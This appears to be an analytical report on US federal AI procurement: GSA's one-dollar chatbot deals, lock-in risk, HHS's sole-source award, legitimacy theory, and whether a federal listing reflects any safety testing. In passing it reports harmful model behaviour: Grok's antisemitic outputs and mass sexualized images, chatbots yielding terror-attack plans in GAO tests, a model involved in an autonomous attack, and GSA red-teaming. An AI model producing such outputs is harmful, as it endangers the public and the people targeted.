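Ask Sage, a competitor whose platform gives agencies access to various AI models, tried to get the deals struck down by filing protests with GAO on August 15, 2025. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, set out the case in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). He argued that the government has to base what it pays for commercial products on catalog or market prices, and that a dollar is neither. He also objected that GSA had bought through a reseller when OneGov was supposed to deal directly with manufacturers, that the products lacked the security authorizations agencies need, and that the deals lasted one year and left later years unclear. Chaillan had an interest in the outcome, because his company would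 find it hard to compete with products sold for a dollar. His complaint about later years is still a good one, because it describes almost exactly the risk that the rules on buying in address.

GAO never ruled on whether the one-dollar price was proper. On December 18, 2025, it dismissed the protest over Claude in GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) and the one over ChatGPT in a separate decision (GAO, 2025). GSA had made both offers by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO treats modifications as contract administration, which it does not review. GAO also found that Ask Sage was not an "interested party" because the company was not a direct bidder for the contract, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). The price was probably proper under current law, because rules on reasonable prices exist mainly to stop the government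 from paying too much.

The one-dollar deals are harder to reconcile with the administration's own policy than with the statute. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It requires agencies to protect themselves against lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that makes switching costly, through contract terms such as those on moving their data to another product and on transparent pricing. GSA cited this memo in its August announcements of both deals. The memo's requirements did not yet bind GSA, because they apply only to purchases that agencies started from about October 2025. But an offer with no price for the second year fits poorly with a policy of transparent pricing.

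GSA has since worked on contract language that would fill part of the gap. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, its draft AI clause aimed, among many other things, to guarantee portability and prevent lock-in. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA issued the clause around the start of October 2026. By then agencies had been using the one-dollar products for up to a year.

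### The lock-in objection

Mike Horton, the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, told FedScoop that the suppliers wanted him to build his organization's work around their products so that he would be stuck with them when the price "turns from $1 a year to being a million dollars a minute". He added that the suppliers weren't paying for integration, the work of connecting a new tool to an agency's own systems, so the agency would spend its own money becoming dependent on them.

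Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, makes the objection more precise. She worries that agencies will stay with one product out of habit, and doesn't think the deals tie them to it technically. At a webinar that FedScoop covered in August 2026, she said that most people keep the tool they have because moving to another one is "such a pain", and that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Taking a tool away may not stop employees from using it, because they can switch to a personal account. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

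She argues that an agency should settle the renewal price before it starts using a tool, because it has more bargaining power then. Suppliers know that an agency can walk away without disruption at that point, but that leaving a year later would mean retraining staff and rebuilding whatever they have made with the tool. Few agencies could have settled the price in advance here, because suppliers had published little about what would happen after the deals ended. According to Google's page at Carahsoft, customers would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's page referred to tiers based on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave only the date access would end.

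The government has been through something like this before. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) recounts how the Biden administration asked technology companies for help after a series of cyberattacks. Microsoft responded with free security upgrades, and federal customers ended up paying higher fees. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft was upgrading software that agencies already depended on, whereas in 2025 an agency could choose from several chatbots that did much the same thing.

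GSA answers with Stanton's point that agencies wanted to try the tools first. Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA official, told FedScoop that the agency had deliberately put time limits on the early deals to lower the barrier to entry, and would look at demand and performance before deciding what came next. On its page for buyers, GSA says OneGov does not create lock-in, because agencies still choose their own products and suppliers still compete for each order.

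This is a good argument for a trial, which was better than signing a five-year contract for something nobody had used. But many agencies did not run what most people would call a trial. GSA's own *Buy SI* advises agencies to start with a small group of users and measure the results. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reports that HHS made ChatGPT available to the whole department and added Claude a couple of months later. Because the price was per agency, 50 users cost the same dollar as 50,000, so agencies had no financial reason to start small.

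### What replaced the dollar

OpenAI's successor deal took effect on October 1, 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. Agencies now pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, at half of OpenAI's usual price. GSA stresses that there is no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI is also waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, which raises the number of potential users to about 23 million.

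Anthropic followed on October 27 with 40% off until January 2029, also without a minimum, and its discount covers state and local governments too. GSA had launched its own AI platform, USAi, in August 2025 as a secure place for agencies to experiment with AI. USAi stopped being free around the time the dollar deals were running out. Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies must now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

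On price, the first round of renewals went better for the government than its critics had predicted, and Horton's fear of a million dollars a minute has not come true. The suppliers offered agencies half price for more than two years with no obligation to buy, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had felt sure that agencies couldn't leave. An agency that dislikes the new terms can still order Gemini for 47 cents or Grok for 42 cents, at least until early 2027.

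Paying by use could even be cheaper than the arrangement before OneGov, which cost $191 per year, or about $16 per month. With OpenAI's 50% discount, an employee would reach $16 after using about $32 worth of tokens at full price each month. With Anthropic's 40% discount, the figure is a little under $27. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day may stay well below either amount, and there is now no charge for an employee who never opens it.

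A small number of heavy users can account for most of an agency's bill. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that 9,000 of an agency's 10,000 employees each use $5 worth of tokens per month at full price, while the other 1,000 write software with AI and use $200 worth each. At half price the agency pays about $1.5 million per year, less than the $1.91 million it would have paid for licenses. The 1,000 heavy users account for more than 80% of that. If they double their use, the bill rises to about $2.7 million, even with no new employees and no change in price. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester have warned about this, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Gartner says suppliers disclose too little about how they count and bill tokens for customers to predict their costs. GSA tells agencies to set usage limits because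 costs "can grow quickly".

A percentage discount also leaves the bill dependent on the supplier's list price. GSA describes the OpenAI deal as "stable, discounted pricing", but even at half the list price, agencies would pay more if OpenAI raised that price.

Anthropic forecasts that its new discounts will save governments $1 billion. If that is the value of a 40% discount, the same usage would cost $2.5 billion at full price, and governments would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. These figures are rough, because the forecast includes state and local customers and Anthropic didn't explain how it was calculated. They still suggest that offering Claude for a dollar for a year was a very good investment.

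The fee for USAi weakens GSA's argument. If the cheap deals were meant to let agencies try AI, a free place to test it was the part of the program most worth keeping. Agencies now have to pay to find out whether they could manage without their current supplier.

### HHS and the award without competition

On October 19, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic's one-dollar offer expired, HHS gave notice that it intended to award the company a contract without open competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis and some administrative functions. It reasoned that Claude belongs to Anthropic and that HHS required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

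This reasoning is circular, because if an agency defines its need as keeping the product it has, only the maker of that product can meet it. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission that HHS depends on Claude. She pointed out that the listed functions are fairly general for a chatbot, and called the department's claim that nobody else could provide them a questionable use of the rules. HHS had been using ChatGPT, which can also chat, draft and summarize, since before it started using Claude. It is hard to believe that no other product could do the work, and the department's claim makes more sense if it meant that switching would be a lot of trouble.

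A more innocent explanation is that HHS was short of time. GSA did not announce Anthropic's successor deal until October 27, so on the day of the notice HHS was about to lose access and no replacement had been made public. The department described the award as a limited bridge to a competition in which several suppliers could win contracts. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had also shown that switching is possible when it began moving Elsa, its internal chatbot, from Claude to Google's Gemini earlier in the year, after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

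The Elsa example mostly supports Tillipman's distinction. Elsa is the FDA's own chatbot, built on another company's model, so engineers can change the model while employees keep using the same tool. Staff who use Claude directly would have to give up the tool and the projects they keep in it. The FDA also acted under pressure from the White House, not because Google had made a better offer.

The HHS notice is the clearest sign so far that an agency can come to feel unable to do without a one-dollar product, in this case within ten months of the product's launch. But it covers only one department and a temporary contract, so it can't show that the government as a whole is locked in. Dependence matters for safety criticism as well as budgets, because a department that can't easily drop a supplier is less free to act on a warning about that supplier's models. The competition that HHS has promised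 will be a better test. If Anthropic has to compete on price and quality and wins, that would be little evidence of dependence, but a second extension without competition would be hard to explain any other way.

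## How does government attention make a company look legitimate?

People who use the same chatbot every morning soon stop asking whether it belongs in their office. Suchman calls this cognitive legitimacy, which an organization has when people find it easy to understand and take it for granted. Suchman also describes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on an audience's self-interest, and moral legitimacy, which rests on people's judgment that the organization is doing the right thing, whether or not they benefit.

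The Stargate launch appealed to many people's self-interest. Trump promised jobs, and builders, chipmakers and power companies could expect orders. The one-dollar deals gave civil servants a smaller but more dependable benefit, a tool that might save them time on paperwork. Support based on self-interest tends to last only as long as the benefit. A town that welcomes a data center for its construction jobs may feel differently once the crews leave.

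Safety critics mostly attack a company's moral legitimacy, arguing that it should not be doing what it does, or at least not in that way. The speakers at the launch ignored that argument but made a moral case of their own, especially when Ellison talked about curing cancer. Some of it reached the public unchallenged. *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025), published by Fortune that evening, gave a paragraph to Ellison's cancer vaccines and quoted nobody from outside the event. Still, a president's approval can settle a moral question only for people who trust the president on it. Suchman thought moral approval was harder to manipulate than self-interest, which seems right, because listeners can often tell when the person praising a company wants credit for its investment.

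Routine use by civil servants has much less moral weight, but it does make the company seem ordinary. Hardly anyone would decide that OpenAI is responsible because a health official used ChatGPT to shorten a memo. But if a chatbot is installed on government computers alongside the word processor, someone who warns that its maker is reckless has to overcome the listener's feeling that, if that were true, the government would have stopped using it by now. The Stargate launch probably did less to make the company seem ordinary, because it is hard to take for granted a project that the president has just called the largest of its kind in history. Calling it "infrastructure" may have helped a little, by putting data centers in the same familiar category as roads and power lines.

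The one-dollar deals, though less dramatic than the Stargate launch, may offer the companies more protection because they can affect people who never heard about the launch. This is a prediction from the theory, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in federal offices.

### Standing by association

There is some evidence that an organization can gain standing from its ties to other institutions. The management scholars Joel Baum and Christine Oliver (1991) studied child care centers in Toronto between 1971 and 1987 and found that those with ties to established institutions were more likely to survive. The advantage grew as competition intensified. It also depended on the kind of center and on how legitimate outsiders considered the tie.

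Child care fits this theory well. Parents can't watch a center all day, so they may judge it by whether an institution they already trust is willing to deal with it. Most people are in a similar position with a frontier AI company, because they can't observe its testing and mostly couldn't evaluate it even if they saw it.

The comparison is limited because ties can also bring money, premises or customers, which might help a center survive even if nobody thought more highly of it.

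### Do government awards act as a seal of approval?

Economists have studied a narrower version of this idea, using grants to small companies. Lerner and Kegler, in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*, call it the certification hypothesis. Investors struggle to judge a young technology company because its founders know far more about it than they do. If government experts have examined the company and given it an award, investors may take the award as a sign of quality and invest.

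Much of the American evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, under which federal agencies spend a fixed share of their outside research budgets on small companies. *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) followed 1,435 companies over ten years, comparing award winners with similar companies that had not won. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions that already had a lot of venture capital. Companies that won several awards did no better than those that won one.

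That last result is easier to explain by certification than by the money itself, because a second grant brings more cash but not much new information. Lerner also found that awards were associated with faster growth mainly in high-technology industries, where investors have the most trouble judging companies for themselves and a signal should be most useful. But officials may simply have chosen companies that were going to grow anyway. Matching can't fully rule this out, since two companies of the same size in the same industry may differ in ways that a grant reviewer notices but an economist doesn't. Lerner and Kegler acknowledge that the two explanations are difficult to separate.

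Sabrina Howell got around much of this problem in *Financing Innovation* (2017) by using the Department of Energy's confidential rankings of SBIR applicants. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), explains the process in detail. Competitions averaged about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Three outside experts reviewed each application, and officials then ranked the applicants in each competition. A separate office decided how many to fund, so the ranking officials didn't know where the cutoff would fall. A company that just missed a grant was therefore probably very similar to one that just got it, and a large difference between them afterwards is good evidence of the grant's effect.

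In the 2014 draft, an initial grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. It also led to three times as many patents within three years.

Howell then tested whether certification could explain this. Investors learned who had won but never saw the rankings. If officials could spot promising companies, higher-ranked winners should have done better than lower-ranked winners, and higher-ranked losers better than lower-ranked losers. Howell found no such pattern, so a rational investor could learn nothing about a company's quality from the award. The better explanation was that companies used the money to build and test prototypes, which they could show to investors. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company, won a grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief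 executive credited the testing, not the award's prestige. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed also thought the grants did not work as certification.

Howell's study is the more convincing of the two, because the comparison at the cutoff largely removes the worry that officials picked better companies. The test shows that investors would have been unwise to treat an award as a seal of approval, but they may have done so anyway, since people do pay attention to seals that mean very little. Howell says the evidence can't rule certification out.

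A later study again suggests signaling. Islam, Fremeth and Marcus (2018), in *Signaling by early stage startups*, found that clean-energy startups with prestigious federal research grants were 12% more likely than matched startups to get venture capital afterwards. The effect lasted only six months, and startups with few or no patents benefited most. Six months is not long to build and test a new energy technology, so at least part of the effect looks like a reaction to the award itself. But the study relies on matching, so it has the same weakness as Lerner's.

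In *The causal effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri and colleagues used a cutoff design like Howell's to study an EU program modeled on SBIR, and they too concluded that the money mattered more than certification. In *The effects of R&D grants*, they caution that there is no direct causal evidence on certification, because grants nearly always deliver the money and the approval together.

On balance, professional investors seem to learn fairly little from a government award. The public might rely more on awards, since most people know less about technology companies than venture capitalists do and have less reason to investigate, but these studies can't show whether it does.

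### What a one-dollar sale tells an outsider

An award is evidence of a company's quality only if a worse company would have had trouble getting it. About five in six applicants for the Department of Energy grants lost, while GSA welcomed rival offers and five AI suppliers ended up with nominal-price deals. The department also gave each winner a meaningful amount of money. An agency that ordered ChatGPT risked a dollar, and OpenAI took on the cost of supplying it. An outsider mostly learns from the low price how much OpenAI wanted the government as a customer.

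An agency that orders ChatGPT shows that it thinks the product is worth trying, but few people doubted that. Islam and colleagues found that awards helped most when a startup had little else to show, whereas OpenAI and Google already have a great deal. Outsiders can't easily see how carefully these companies test their models, and a department's decision to spend a dollar is almost no evidence of that.

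Howell's findings suggest that the deals could also help the companies by giving them somewhere to demonstrate their products. Anthropic's account of a federal security team that used Claude to find and fix a serious vulnerability is more like a prototype than a certificate, because a reader can consider what the model did and how hard it was. This is a respectable way to gain credibility, but it demonstrates capability, which may alarm someone who worries that the models are too dangerous.

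### What investors did when Trump announced Stargate

The partners' share prices give the most direct evidence of how any audience reacted to the launch. News of the venture leaked before Trump spoke on January 21, and Oracle's shares closed more than 7% higher that day, according to Quartz's *Oracle stock climbs 7%*. For the next day, Hansen (2025), in *AI Stocks Jump on Trump’s $500 Billion Stargate Announcement*, an article for the investment research company Morningstar, reported these changes:

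| Shares | Change on January 22, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Arm | Nearly +16% |
| SoftBank | Nearly +11% |
| Oracle | +6.7% |
| Nvidia | +4.4% |
| Microsoft | +4.1% |
| Two funds that hold AI shares | +1.4% and +2.2% (afternoon) |
| US market as a whole | +0.5% |

The partners' shares easily beat both the market and the AI funds, and Oracle gained about 14% over the two days. Investors had just learned of a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers and which companies would supply them, so the shares would probably have risen even if Altman had made the announcement at OpenAI's own offices. Appearing with the president may have added to the gains, but the price changes alone don't show how much.

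Companies outside the venture gained too. Before the market opened on January 22, the server maker Dell was up 4.3% and the power company Vistra 3.8%, while Nvidia was up 2.7% and Microsoft 1.1%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle surges, chip stocks rise as Trump unveils $500 bln AI plan* (2025). The founders had not named Dell or Vistra as partners, so investors were presumably thinking about who would sell the servers and electricity.

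Oracle may have had its own reason to rebound. Gallagher (2025), in *Stargate Sends Oracle's Valuation Back into Orbit*, noted that its shares had dropped 15% after a disappointing revenue forecast in December, and that the new gains brought them back near their record. Stargate's effect on Oracle's profits was also uncertain. A commentator in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle takes run at cloud's big three with Trump-backed AI pact* (2025) found it "really hard" to say whether it would be great or terrible.

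The analysts Hansen interviewed were also cautious. Eric Compton of Morningstar had been fairly confident before the launch that heavy AI spending was already settled for 2025, and he thought the details of Stargate were vague. Mark Hackett, a strategist at the insurer Nationwide, said such unclear news can produce unusually large swings. He thought the administration's comments were supportive but didn't fundamentally change things for the companies.

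Timing doesn't separate the endorsement from the business news either. Oracle's stock first jumped before Trump had spoken publicly about the venture, but journalists had already reported that Ellison was expected at the White House, so investors got both pieces of news together. It would be more useful to compare this deal with one of similar size that the same companies announced without a president, and to adjust for how much of each deal investors already expected.

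Even a clean result would not cover OpenAI, the company that matters most here, because it had no publicly traded shares at the time. The result would also be evidence of only one kind of legitimacy. A share price rises when investors expect more profit, and they can expect that from a company whose conduct they think is terrible, as tobacco investors sometimes have.

### How the companies used the federal deals

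OpenAI's post announcing the one-dollar offer was ordinary sales material, mostly about usefulness. OpenAI presented the offer as delivering "a core pillar" of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and promised public servants tools with "strong guardrails, high transparency". It also reported that 85% of participants in a 12-week pilot at North Carolina's state treasury had a positive experience, and gave a contact address for agencies that wanted to learn more.

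Anthropic emphasized safety more. In *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude*, the company announced that Claude had joined GSA's catalog and wrote that "rigorous safety testing" and strict usage policies, among other things, had made it "uniquely suited" to public sector and national security work. The company also mentioned its partnerships with national laboratories and the use of Claude in defense and intelligence work.

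Someone who reads that the government can now buy Claude, and in the next paragraph that Claude is rigorously tested, could easily assume that GSA had checked that testing, though Anthropic did not claim this. "Uniquely suited" is also a strong phrase, given that GSA had listed Claude alongside two direct competitors.

These posts show that both companies thought a federal deal was worth advertising, but not whether the advertising worked. The companies wrote mainly for agencies that might place an order, and the posts contain no evidence that they reassured worried members of the public.

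### What contractors may not say

GSA's advertising clause, 552.203-71, allows a contractor to mention its contract but not to imply that the government prefers its product or considers it "superior to other products or services". OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts probably comply, because the companies did not attribute their praise of their own products to GSA.

The clause is narrower than its wording suggests. It covers contracts, so it doesn't apply to Stargate, for which Trump announced no federal contract. OpenAI could use the president's praise in its advertising without breaching the clause.

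The clause also binds only "the Contractor", which for the ChatGPT and Claude deals was the reseller, Carahsoft. On its face, it therefore restricted what Carahsoft could advertise, but not what OpenAI and Anthropic could, unless their own agreements with Carahsoft or GSA contained something similar. Perplexity signed with GSA directly, so it is itself the contractor.

GSA's *503.570-2 Contract clause* requires the restriction only in contracts that GSA expects to exceed the "simplified acquisition threshold", the amount below which federal buyers can use quicker procedures. A one-dollar order is far below that amount, but the threshold applies to the whole contract, and Carahsoft's covers much more than a few one-dollar orders. A separate contract with only token sales might not need the clause.

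The Interior Department's similar clause, *1452.203-70 Restrictions on Endorsements* (1996), lets a contractor ask the contracting officer to decide whether a piece of promotional material is proper. This is a sensible safeguard that GSA's clause doesn't offer.

The biggest gap is that the clause restricts what the seller can say, but not the buyer. If Carahsoft had advertised that GSA considered ChatGPT "best-in-class", it would very likely have broken the ban on claiming superiority. Carahsoft didn't need to, because GSA had already published that compliment in a release on a government website, where any customer could find it.

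GSA wants its contractors to avoid even the appearance of bias, and readers can't be expected to know which official superlatives to ignore, though GSA could fairly reply that this is just how press offices talk.

### What officials may not say

The federal ethics rule on endorsements, section 2635.702 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers officials such as Rigas and Gruenbaum. It is strict enough to bar an assistant attorney general from using that title to recommend a novel about organized crime on its cover. GSA's officials have a better justification, because their job includes telling agencies what they can buy, at what price and how to order it. But calling the product best in class goes beyond what buyers need to know. The rule has an exception for agencies with legal authority to promote products, but it fits a purchasing agency less well than it fits the Commerce Department.

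An ethics office might well let the wording pass. If it didn't, GSA itself would normally decide on any discipline, since the rules make each agency responsible for its own employees. The rules also give outsiders no right they can enforce in court against the government or its staff, so neither a competitor nor a safety group could sue over the wording.

The president can recommend any company he likes, because the ethics rules count him as an employee only in their sections on gifts. These restrictions therefore apply to resellers and civil servants, whose praise few people would notice, but not to the official with the largest audience in the country.

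## Does a federal listing mean the model was checked for safety?

When GSA added Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to its nominal-price deals in September 2025, it settled only the price. GSA staff were still testing Grok for safety after the deal and had not let it onto the agency's AI platform, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. Yet Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that the administration had "approved" Grok for every agency, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. Both "approved" and "cleared" suggest that somebody had tested Grok and found nothing seriously wrong.

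### The checks before an agency uses a model

People use "safety" to mean at least three things. Data security means that outsiders can't get at what a civil servant types into a chatbot. Reliability means that the answers are accurate and free of bias or abuse. Dangerous capability is a model's ability to do serious harm or help someone else do it, such as by planning an attack or breaking into computer systems. A chatbot that keeps its users' files secure can still give them false answers.

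Before a federal employee can use an AI product, it may go through four checks:

| Check | Who checks | What they look at | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the GSA schedule | GSA contracting officers | The seller's finances, track record and prices, and whether it accepts federal contract terms | How the model behaves |
| FedRAMP authorization | An independent assessor, then federal reviewers | How the cloud service protects data | Reliability and dangerous capability |
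| Authority to operate | The agency that will use the product | Whether the security risk of running it is acceptable | Mostly the same things as FedRAMP |
| Risk rules in OMB memorandum M-25-21 | The agency that will use the product | Testing, monitoring and human oversight of "high-impact" uses | Everyday office use, and dangers unrelated to the agency's own use |

A listing most directly reflects the check for GSA's schedule, which is the least informative check about the model itself. GSA called the schedule a "trusted path into the federal marketplace" when it added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and Gruenbaum said the agency was focused on models that prioritize truthfulness and accuracy, but neither statement describes a test that a model has to pass. For products that came in through a reseller, the business that had satisfied GSA's contracting officers was Carahsoft, not the developer.

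FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is a more demanding check. An assessor, usually hired by the company, examines things like encryption, who can log in, and how the company would respond to a breach. This is very important to an agency that holds tax returns or medical records. But GSA tells buyers that cloud providers must be FedRAMP-authorized "or in the process of obtaining authorization", so it can list a product before the security review is finished. The listing may even help prompt the review. Sources told FedScoop in August 2025 that the one-dollar deals seemed designed to get agencies to authorize the products sooner. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* also reported that GSA was considering a faster route through FedRAMP for the companies involved.

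FedRAMP authorizes a service, but the models in it can change afterward. In August 2026 OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this was only weeks after one of those models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP's reviewers assess whether the service keeps government data safe, and the attack had no bearing on that, so FedRAMP had not failed.

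An authority to operate is a senior agency official's decision to accept the risk of running a system. GSA encourages agencies to reuse an authorization that another agency has already granted. This avoids a lot of duplicate work, but the second agency may miss problems that the first one missed.

The fourth check comes closest to testing whether a model is good enough for its job. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets rules for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, and keep people in charge. These rules would cover a system that decides who gets disability benefits but not a chatbot that shortens memos. Most of what HHS said it needed Claude for, such as drafting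 and summarizing, would probably fall outside them.

None of the four checks is meant to find dangerous capability. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO covertly tested the four models in the spring of 2026 and obtained information from each that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. All four are on GSA's price list, but GAO tested the commercial products, which the companies said they had since improved. GAO ran the tests at a senator's request, not because any agency needed the results for a purchase.

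### GSA's own tests

GSA does test how models behave, but for its USAi platform rather than for a federal listing. The agency now describes the platform as an "evaluation suite". Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop in August 2025 that the agency approved families of models for the platform "based on their passing of these evaluation sets". The results go to a safety board, which judges whether a model's behavior meets its standards.

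Part of this work was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. FedScoop reported that GSA used a red-teaming system called ViolentUTF, but the agency did not say whether it also tested how readily its in-house chatbot would spread misinformation. From Whitman's description, the tests mainly measure reliability and how easily a user can push a model into bad answers. They may also test some dangerous capabilities if the testers ask for dangerous things, but they are not a thorough attempt to find the worst a model could do.

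GSA uses these tests to decide which models to offer on USAi, and they are the closest thing to a safety check in the process. But a company can get onto the price list without passing them, and Grok is the clearest example.

### How Grok got onto the list

In early July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial comments about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologized and blamed an update to its code. Days later, on July 14, xAI announced that it had joined the GSA schedule and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

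By mid-August, Grok's federal listing had disappeared from Carahsoft's website. GSA had made its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a similar one with xAI had reportedly fallen through because of Grok's antisemitic posts. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence did not necessarily mean it had been excluded. The agency cited its "uncompromising evaluation standards" and said its mission was to ensure every AI tool in the government met "the highest standards of security, reliability, and trustworthiness". Taken at face value, that statement implied that Grok would return only after passing an evaluation.

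Later that month Wired published emails from inside GSA. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes one in which Gruenbaum told his team that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The reason he gave for restoring Grok was an instruction from the White House, and the part Engadget quotes doesn't mention any evaluation. This doesn't prove that Grok skipped a test, since the schedule didn't include a test of how models behave.

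The 42-cent deal followed on September 25. In its announcement, GSA (2025) promised "secure access" to Grok, and Musk thanked Trump and his administration for making it possible. GSA also offered agencies an "upgrade path" to versions of Grok in line with FedRAMP and Pentagon security levels, which implies that the 42-cent version didn't yet meet them. So for Grok, the listing was weak evidence even of data security, the one kind of safety that the federal checks cover well.

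### What GSA's testers found

From late December 2025, people used Grok to make sexualized images of women without their consent, and of children. Researchers estimated that it produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren later sent to the defense secretary (Warren 2026). In January Musk announced that xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers.

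That scandal involved the public version of Grok. A department that buys Grok to summarize documents might never use it to make images, so the scandal is not direct evidence of how Grok performs in an office. It is better evidence about xAI, because it suggests the company released a powerful tool without adequate safeguards and was slow to fix it.

On February 27, 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* reported that GSA's own AI team had also sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. In other words, Grok was too willing to do harmful things when nobody had added extra protections. Futurism's *Dark Horse* reported that the worries reached Ed Forst, then the head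 of GSA.

Grok was still not available on USAi at that point, largely because of safety concerns. But in the preceding weeks, someone had told GSA officials to put xAI's logo on the platform, so a visitor would have seen it even though the platform offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Much of this comes from people the Journal did not name, and a report about "unguarded configurations" may not describe how the model behaves once an agency adds its own filters. But Gruenbaum's reply makes the account more believable, because he didn't dispute that the report existed or deny its findings. He said that GSA rigorously evaluated frontier models, including xAI's, had "followed established procedures" with Grok, and still meant to keep Grok on the schedule. If those procedures allow GSA to keep selling a product that its own testers have warned about, then following them is weak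 evidence that the product is safe.

The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, found in a classified review in November 2024 that Grok raised security concerns that other models did not, the Journal reported. The Pentagon still agreed in February 2026 to let Grok into classified systems. Its spokesman called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies". Warren's letter asked the defense secretary whether the department had tested Grok.

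### The letters asking for Grok's removal

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, led three letters to OMB's director, Russell Vought. More than 30 groups signed the first, on August 28, 2025, according to Axios. The signers, who included Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America, wanted OMB to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They also argued in one passage that agencies should not trust any large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Grok, until Congress passed robust regulation (Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*).

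The groups sent the second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), on October 29, after the 42-cent deal. They asked OMB to suspend Grok's deployment, disclose whether anyone had checked it against the administration's own rules, and make publication of any safety tests a condition of buying it. The main new charge in the third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (February 2, 2026), concerned the sexualized images. In that letter, 30 groups also asked for a formal investigation of how Grok had been approved.

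Most of the signatories opposed much of what Trump was doing, but they based their argument on his own policies. In July 2025 he had signed an executive order against "woke AI", directing agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A chatbot that praises Hitler fits that description poorly. The groups also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. When Senator Jacky Rosen confronted him with examples of Grok's antisemitism during his Senate testimony in September, he answered that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate".

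The groups called this an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs broke the order. That describes the outputs fairly, but Kratsios did not say that agencies couldn't buy Grok, and xAI could reply that it had already fixed the fault. Still, the argument was awkward for the administration, which had made truthfulness a condition of sale and then never explained publicly how Grok met it.

Their other argument was that M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. This argument is weaker than it sounds in the letters, because the requirement covers only high-impact uses and applies to the agency using the system. GSA can list Grok without putting it to a high-impact use, and an agency that uses it to tidy up emails may not be covered either. The groups had found a gap in the rules more than a clear violation of them.

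The groups told Decrypt that OMB did not answer the first two letters. Gruenbaum's statement to the Journal is the closest thing to a reply from GSA, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Despite the campaign, GSA's page for buyers still listed Grok on November 25, 2026. The page gave its price, who could order it and how, but no test results. Grok may even have become more prominent. In September, Musk shared a post claiming that it was helping to power America.gov, a new government AI website (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026)).

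In GSA's defense, it runs a catalog, and each agency has to decide for itself whether a product suits its work and is secure enough to run. But agencies can only decide well if they know what GSA knows, and GSA's page does not mention that its own team had raised concerns.

### Newer rules on testing and neutrality

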